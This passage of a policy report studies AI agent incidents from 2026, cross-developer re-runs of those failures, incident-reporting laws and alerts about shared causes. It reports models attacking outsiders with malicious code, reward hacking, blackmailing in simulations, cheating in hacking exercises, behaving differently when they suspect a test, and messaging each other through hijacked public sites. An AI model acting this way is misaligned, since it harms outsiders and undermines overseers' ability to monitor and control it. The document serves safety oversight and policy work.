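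Anthropic has a partial explanation for that gap. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on early exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The two versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises. A later experiment with extra alignment training isolated it better. A half-trained copy of the model that got more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, against 4.1 for the released model.

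That decision was specific to one model, so it can't explain why the other seven also failed in 12 to 39 per cent of runs. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have a model-specific problem as well as one it shares with the rest of the Claude family.

The third scenario was a simplified version of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. To get the flag, a model had to exploit an internal package manager, reach a simulated Hugging Face from there and steal a private dataset. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that variant in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well instead of doing it properly.

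This is causal evidence that such training can produce this kind of attack, but not that OpenAI's models attacked for that reason. Anthropic ran only its own models, so it also did not confirm that the original models fail in the rebuilt scenario. The eight zeros could mean that Claude models lack the fault, or that the simplified version left out something that had influenced OpenAI's agents.

Tests on one company's models can't establish an industry-wide cause, however many models they include. All eight models came from the same developer. The fault could have come from that developer's own data or training exercises, or from methods that every developer uses, and the results would look the same either way. Only tests on other companies' models can distinguish between these explanations.

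In the replays, a model's ranking also depended heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing malicious code, but almost never declined from the point where the internal research model began attacking neighbouring systems. A tester who had recreated only one of these incidents would have been wrong about how Opus 5 behaves in the other.

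### Tests on several developers' models

The best-known test of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), published a year before the summer's incidents. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. These results suggest an industry-wide failure, though the researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options.

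That August, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic reported that every model it studied, from both companies, would at least sometimes attempt blackmail in a simulation. These models are now old, and the scenarios did not come from incident reports.

A closer match came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute published results on cheating in hacking exercises. It counted any shortcut that went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, and both developers' models cheated. Ordinary cheating therefore looks like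 a shared weakness, at least at these two companies.

The institute later re-ran its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clues that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of every action.

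The researchers ran ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI 225 times each, and in 42 per cent of runs the model continued the attack or prepared to. Opus 5.5 never attacked, while Mythos 5 continued every time when all 16 clues were in place. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

The researchers also asked the models, separately from the task, whether attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including both OpenAI models, often attacked in situations where they answered yes. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only three Claude models showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions. The inconsistency can look common to two developers or specific to one depending on the question, so a tester should choose the measure before seeing the results.

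A restart can't show how often a model would begin such an attack on its own, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and the researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60 per cent |
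| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7 per cent |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0 per cent |

In the original incident, faulty prompts might have exaggerated the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models. In the re-run, every model faced the same 100 exercises, and Mythos 5 still attacked far more often than the rest. But each developer has at least one model that often attacked and one that never did, so you can predict little about a model's attack rate from who made it. Attacking outsiders is not specific to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic, although the rate varies enormously between models.

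A rate of zero can also mislead. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an account. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed, so a regulator should not treat it as free of the fault. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

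Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no information about how either company trains its models. The re-run shows that models from two developers behave this way, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same for both.

Mythos 5 is an outlier in both the institute's results and Anthropic's, but by very different margins. Its rate was under three times that of Opus 5 in Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario and about 60 times in the institute's exercises. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions, which probably explains part of the difference. The two tests are also not fully independent. Both used versions of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, and the institute used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and classify the results.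 A flaw in Petri could therefore affect both sets of results.

### What can distort the results

A model may recognise that its surroundings are fake, which can raise or lower the measured failure rate. If it concludes that nobody real can get hurt, it may attack more readily than it would in a real situation. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, every model that took a severely harmful action had first reasoned, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of the institute's runs, against 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models, so Astra's 32 per cent rate of attempted delivery is hard to compare with theirs.

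A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Anthropic credits its training for the decline in attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the decline comes from better alignment and how much from the models recognising the test.

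A tester still shouldn't dismiss a failure because the model called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 gave the same reason when it attacked real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figure that its models expressed such beliefs in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from real work.

The re-run may not show how released products would behave, because the institute switched off the developers' hacking filters. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, triggering soon after the model read its instructions. Testing without filters shows whether models share a tendency, but finding out whether the public is exposed to it requires testing the finished product. A regulator deciding whom to warn needs the unfiltered result, because companies also use models internally without those filters.

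The original model may not be available either. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an OpenAI research prototype. An outside tester could run these only if the developer had kept them and agreed to help. The public version of a model may also have changed since the report, and a real failure could seem impossible to reproduce if testers use a later release.

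Re-running an attack is also dangerous if the isolation fails again. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Who can run these tests now

The UK AI Security Institute is in the best position to re-run a reported failure on other models. It was still reporting results from tests of unreleased models in December 2026, in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). For its re-run, it could read the full written reasoning of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which ordinary customers can't. Anthropic also agreed to let a small group of researchers at each organisation read the unredacted records of the incident.

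This access depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with the two governments' testing bodies voluntary. OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, so that it could test defences against biological misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, and found two new security flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day.

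METR has detailed access, but to one company at a time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets it question employees and see records from outside the period of the incidents. The British institute is also sharing its records with METR. METR can therefore compare detailed evidence from two developers and a government tester, if its agreements allow this.

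Developers can test competitors' public models without permission, but normally only with the filters on and without seeing the models' full reasoning. In their 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoided this problem by relaxing some safeguards for each other.

The institute's re-run included no models from Google or Meta, although models from both companies broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. A regulator who wanted to know whether those models share the behaviour would have to persuade the two companies to take part, or settle for testing the versions they sell.

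## Who can combine incident reports, and what the reports must record

A tester can re-run a failure only if somebody has described it in enough detail to recreate it. Somebody also has to suspect that other developers share the cause, which is much easier after reading several developers' reports. Current laws help little with either, because they require few details and mostly move information one way, from developers to governments.

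### Details that expose a shared cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan list the information investigators need to determine why an agent failed. They propose that the incident report include the exact version of the model and the system around it, settings such as the random seed, the agent's tools and what those tools let it do, and activity logs with private material removed. The developer would keep the rest for investigators, including the complete logs and a record of what changed in each new version.

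That list is designed to explain one incident. An analyst comparing developers also needs to know who else was exposed and how thoroughly each developer has looked for incidents.

| Detail in the report | 2026 incidents it would have linked |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which other models share its training | Mythos 5's malicious package in Irregular's test and its attempt to plant malicious code in the UK institute's test |
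| Outside suppliers, software and test environments | The incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in Irregular's environment |
| Source of the data or training tasks, if known | None so far |
| Conditions of the failure: task, instructions, tools and obstacles | The attacks by Opus 4.7 and by OpenAI's and Google's models, through the matching company name |
| Accounts, access tokens and messages that the agent used or left behind | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's test, probably through the reused GitHub token |
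| Exposure | None directly, but it would show whether OpenAI's alleged 80 or more losses of control were a higher rate than Anthropic's |
| Whether the developer searched for earlier cases, and which records it covered | The January incident with Opus 4.6 and the three that Anthropic disclosed in July |

The supplier's actual name has to be in the report. It would have connected the most incidents, and a developer can record it in one line. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that blamed Meta's incident on a third party's misconfiguration. A regulator who read "a third party" in two filings would know what to ask next but couldn't tell whether the two developers meant the same firm.

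Developers will often have to enter "unknown" for the data source. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could not immediately say why. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. If developers record what changed in each version, investigators can still compare those records later and see, for example, whether two developers bought the same training tasks shortly before their agents began misbehaving.

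The last row matters because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's July search missed the January incident. If a report states which records the developer searched, a reader can ask about the others.

The records also have to exist. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Anthropic could find the January incident because it still had the test records, but it might have found no trace of a similar incident in a customer's product.

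### What the laws require

New York and Illinois use the same short reporting form as California, although Illinois doesn't require developers to fill in the entry about internal use. A developer could mention its supplier in the description, but none of these laws requires it to.

The EU requires more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, developers that sign the Code of Practice must report the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. A full chain of events would normally reveal a supplier, but the institute's list does not include exposure. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

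The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that asking for a root cause on a short deadline can produce premature and unreliable reports. The forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in longer deadlines, but Anthropic's experience supports the point, since the company took about two months to replace its first explanation with a better one. A regulator can avoid the problem by asking for facts first (version, supplier, dates, number of runs) and the cause later. The EU code works roughly this way, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In the three American states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

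### What state agencies may pass on

The three state laws differ more in what an agency can do with a report. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. The AGORA source is a copy of the California law in an online archive, and Section 1422 takes effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
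|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The responsible state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who may receive it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| If the developer reports under approved federal rules instead | The state need not get a copy | The state gets a copy at the same time | The state need not get a copy |
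| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

"Appropriate state agencies" most naturally means a state's own agencies, so California probably couldn't send a report to New York. New York could probably send one to California, and New York's law lists the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share reports. California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing anything on, whereas New York may consider them.

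None of the three laws lists other developers among the possible recipients. An agency could probably still send them its own warning without forwarding the report, since these provisions cover the reports themselves. But SB 53's section on incident reports doesn't let California's office require a developer to search its logs if that developer hasn't reported an incident.

From January 2027, the Illinois law requires each large developer to name three contacts to answer questions about the law from the state agency "or other governmental entities". This could help agencies elsewhere, which would at least know whom to contact with an urgent question.

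California also has a way to warn possible victims. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers the state's public bodies free membership in a national network for sharing cybersecurity warnings. Through it, a health agency could learn how to recognize an intruding AI agent, but the network does not connect developers.

### Who else could read across developers

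The European AI Office has the strongest formal powers to combine incident reports. Developers must send it reports, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office could therefore read one developer's report and require the others to answer questions about it, a power that no American state agency clearly has.

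In practice the office may struggle. The Next Web reported in August that the unit that uses these powers has 36 people. The duty to report also covers only serious incidents, so the office will never receive reports of many near misses.

The office has at least one report from the 2026 incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant site and used it to send each other messages. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report. In July, an agent in the UK institute's test left messages on GitHub for other agents to find. Either case alone might look like an oddity, but somebody with both reports would have reason to ask every developer whether its agents communicate through public websites.

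US federal bodies have some useful information but no general pool of incident reports. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The center can use this access to test several developers' models, but not to learn what has gone wrong inside the companies.

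A presidential order in June also created a voluntary clearinghouse, involving the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, to find and fix software vulnerabilities (CGTN (2026)). Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a related group in which AI developers and essential services share vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. The Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's models exploited would fit these channels well, but a model's willingness to attack outsiders would not, because it isn't a software flaw.

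The government's framework for reviewing frontier models might also cover incidents, but it's confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish it.

Congress could create a single recipient for incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours whenever they lost control of a model, even if no one was harmed. It would have covered more of the 2026 incidents than SB 53 does. But the bill requires little detail in each report and gives the department no power to demand more, so the department might collect reports on more incidents but find them hard to compare.

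The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and what it may tell one developer about another presumably depends on its agreements with them. In its own July incident, it told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement six days after stopping the tests.

### Voluntary agreements

President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step creates a shared alert, but an auditing firm that works for several developers might still help if it notices that they share a supplier. Illinois will also require independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit reports go to the same two bodies that receive incident reports.

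Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. If the Call had existed in July, it would have covered only two of the four developers that Irregular's fault affected.

All four already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025, the forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Recipients may use this information only for nine safety and security purposes. One is finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, which would cover searching their logs.

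A misconfigured test environment doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. It is a weakness in a supplier's system, but it also exposed what the models would do. Regardless of what the agreement allowed, Google and Meta learned of their incidents from Irregular. The forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

The forum wants to bring in more companies and explore sharing with governments. Its current membership leaves important gaps. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba report to Chinese authorities, under rules that mainly concern unlawful content.

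Suppliers can notice a shared fault before anyone else, as Irregular did, but the state laws put the duty to report on developers. Irregular could perhaps have used California's portal as a member of the public, but the incident would have fallen below the threshold, and suppliers have little reason to report their own mistakes voluntarily. A regulator could require developers to buy only from suppliers that agree to notify every affected customer and give the regulator a customer list on request. That would keep the legal duty on companies the regulator already oversees.

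### When to alert other countries

Some shared causes will cross borders. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (April 2026), Gomez and Machado proposed eight criteria. An assessor applies them in sequence to decide whether to escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert, or take no international action.

The first two criteria remove incidents that AI did not cause and those that existing law excludes, such as military uses. The third escalates three kinds of incident immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

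Under the fourth criterion, the assessor judges an incident together with earlier ones that share its root cause and occurred within a set period. Later criteria cover how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it requires help from other countries, and whether it does irreversible damage abroad. The last criterion triggers an alert when a near miss reveals a problem that other developers or countries may have.

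Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One of the five involved sexualised fake images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Any single image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but the researchers rated the whole pattern 4 or 5, high enough to escalate. An assessor who looked at images one at a time would have missed the pattern. SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents, but EU rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

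The grouping still requires judgement. Elsewhere in the paper, the same images reach only level 3 in any one category of harm, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity.

The pattern criterion has a more basic problem with common-mode failures, because it requires an assessor to know that incidents share a root cause, which is usually not yet known. Gomez and Machado accept that spotting patterns requires data from several developers, shared definitions and compatible formats. These are still missing, and Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. One way around the problem is to allow an alert when a shared cause is suspected, but require confirmation before escalating.

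The length of the period matters too. At least two months separated the January incident in Irregular's environment from the next known one there, so a one-month limit based on incident dates would have split the two. A limit based on discovery dates would have kept them together, because the developers learned of all the Irregular incidents in July and August.

### From suspicion to public notice

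Once a regulator suspects a shared cause, it can take four steps.

1. Send a confidential alert to the other developers and any suspected supplier. It should describe the suspected cause, the signs to look for and the estimated chance that the cause is shared, without naming the developer that reported.
2. Ask each developer to preserve its logs, search them and reply by a set date. The reply should give the number of runs searched and the period covered, even if the developer found nothing.
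3. Re-run the failure on other developers' models while the searches continue.
4. Publish a notice when the fix is in place, or on a date set in the first alert. It should give the cause, the number of developers affected and the names of any that did not search.

If Anthropic had reported to such a regulator on July 27, the day it notified Irregular, the regulator could have asked Irregular who else used the environment and known about all four developers by early August. The public did not learn about Google until September 18. The regulator should still contact developers directly, because a supplier may underestimate its own fault, as Irregular may have done.

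These steps go faster if everyone has agreed on them beforehand. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. A developer might commit to suspending all tests with a supplier within an hour of learning that the supplier's isolation had failed. Mengesha expects companies to resist because such plans limit their freedom to decide during a crisis. But without the plans, each company would have to guess what the others would do.

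### Objections to sharing alerts

Frequent warnings will include many false alarms. If a regulator sends one whenever the chance of a shared cause reaches 5 per cent, up to 19 in 20 could be wrong. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Each warning can therefore leave recipients less attentive to the next. A regulator can limit this effect by at first asking recipients only to search their logs, stating its confidence honestly, and telling them when it has ruled out a shared cause.

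A reporting company's trade secrets are easier to protect than its identity. Other developers need to know which test environment failed and what to look for, but they don't need the company's prompts or training methods. However, there are so few frontier developers that competitors might guess which company was involved from an alert about an agent that published a malicious Python package. The supplier's reputation is also at risk, which is a good reason to keep the first alert confidential and let the supplier respond before the public notice.

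Legal exposure is probably the most serious obstacle to sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting duties. An alert can create such a duty, because a developer that searches its logs and finds a critical safety incident must report it, but would have nothing to report if it never searched. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from public records requests. Aviation goes further, as its investigations aim to prevent accidents and do not assign blame.

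None of this should protect a company from the consequences of its conduct. A regulator could agree not to use a developer's promptly filed report as evidence against it, and still investigate the incident by other means. It could also penalise developers more for refusing to search for incidents than for an incident that a search uncovers. Competition law is a separate concern when rivals exchange information directly. The forum designed its legal arrangements partly to comply with antitrust rules. If a regulator relayed the alerts, developers would need less direct contact with each other.

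Attack details need the most care, because readers of an alert could use them to exploit a fault that nobody has fixed. During the week when OpenAI withheld Artifactory's name, a confidential alert could have named the product and recommended that other developers disconnect it, without explaining how the models got through it. Those developers would have needed the full technique only to test the patch.
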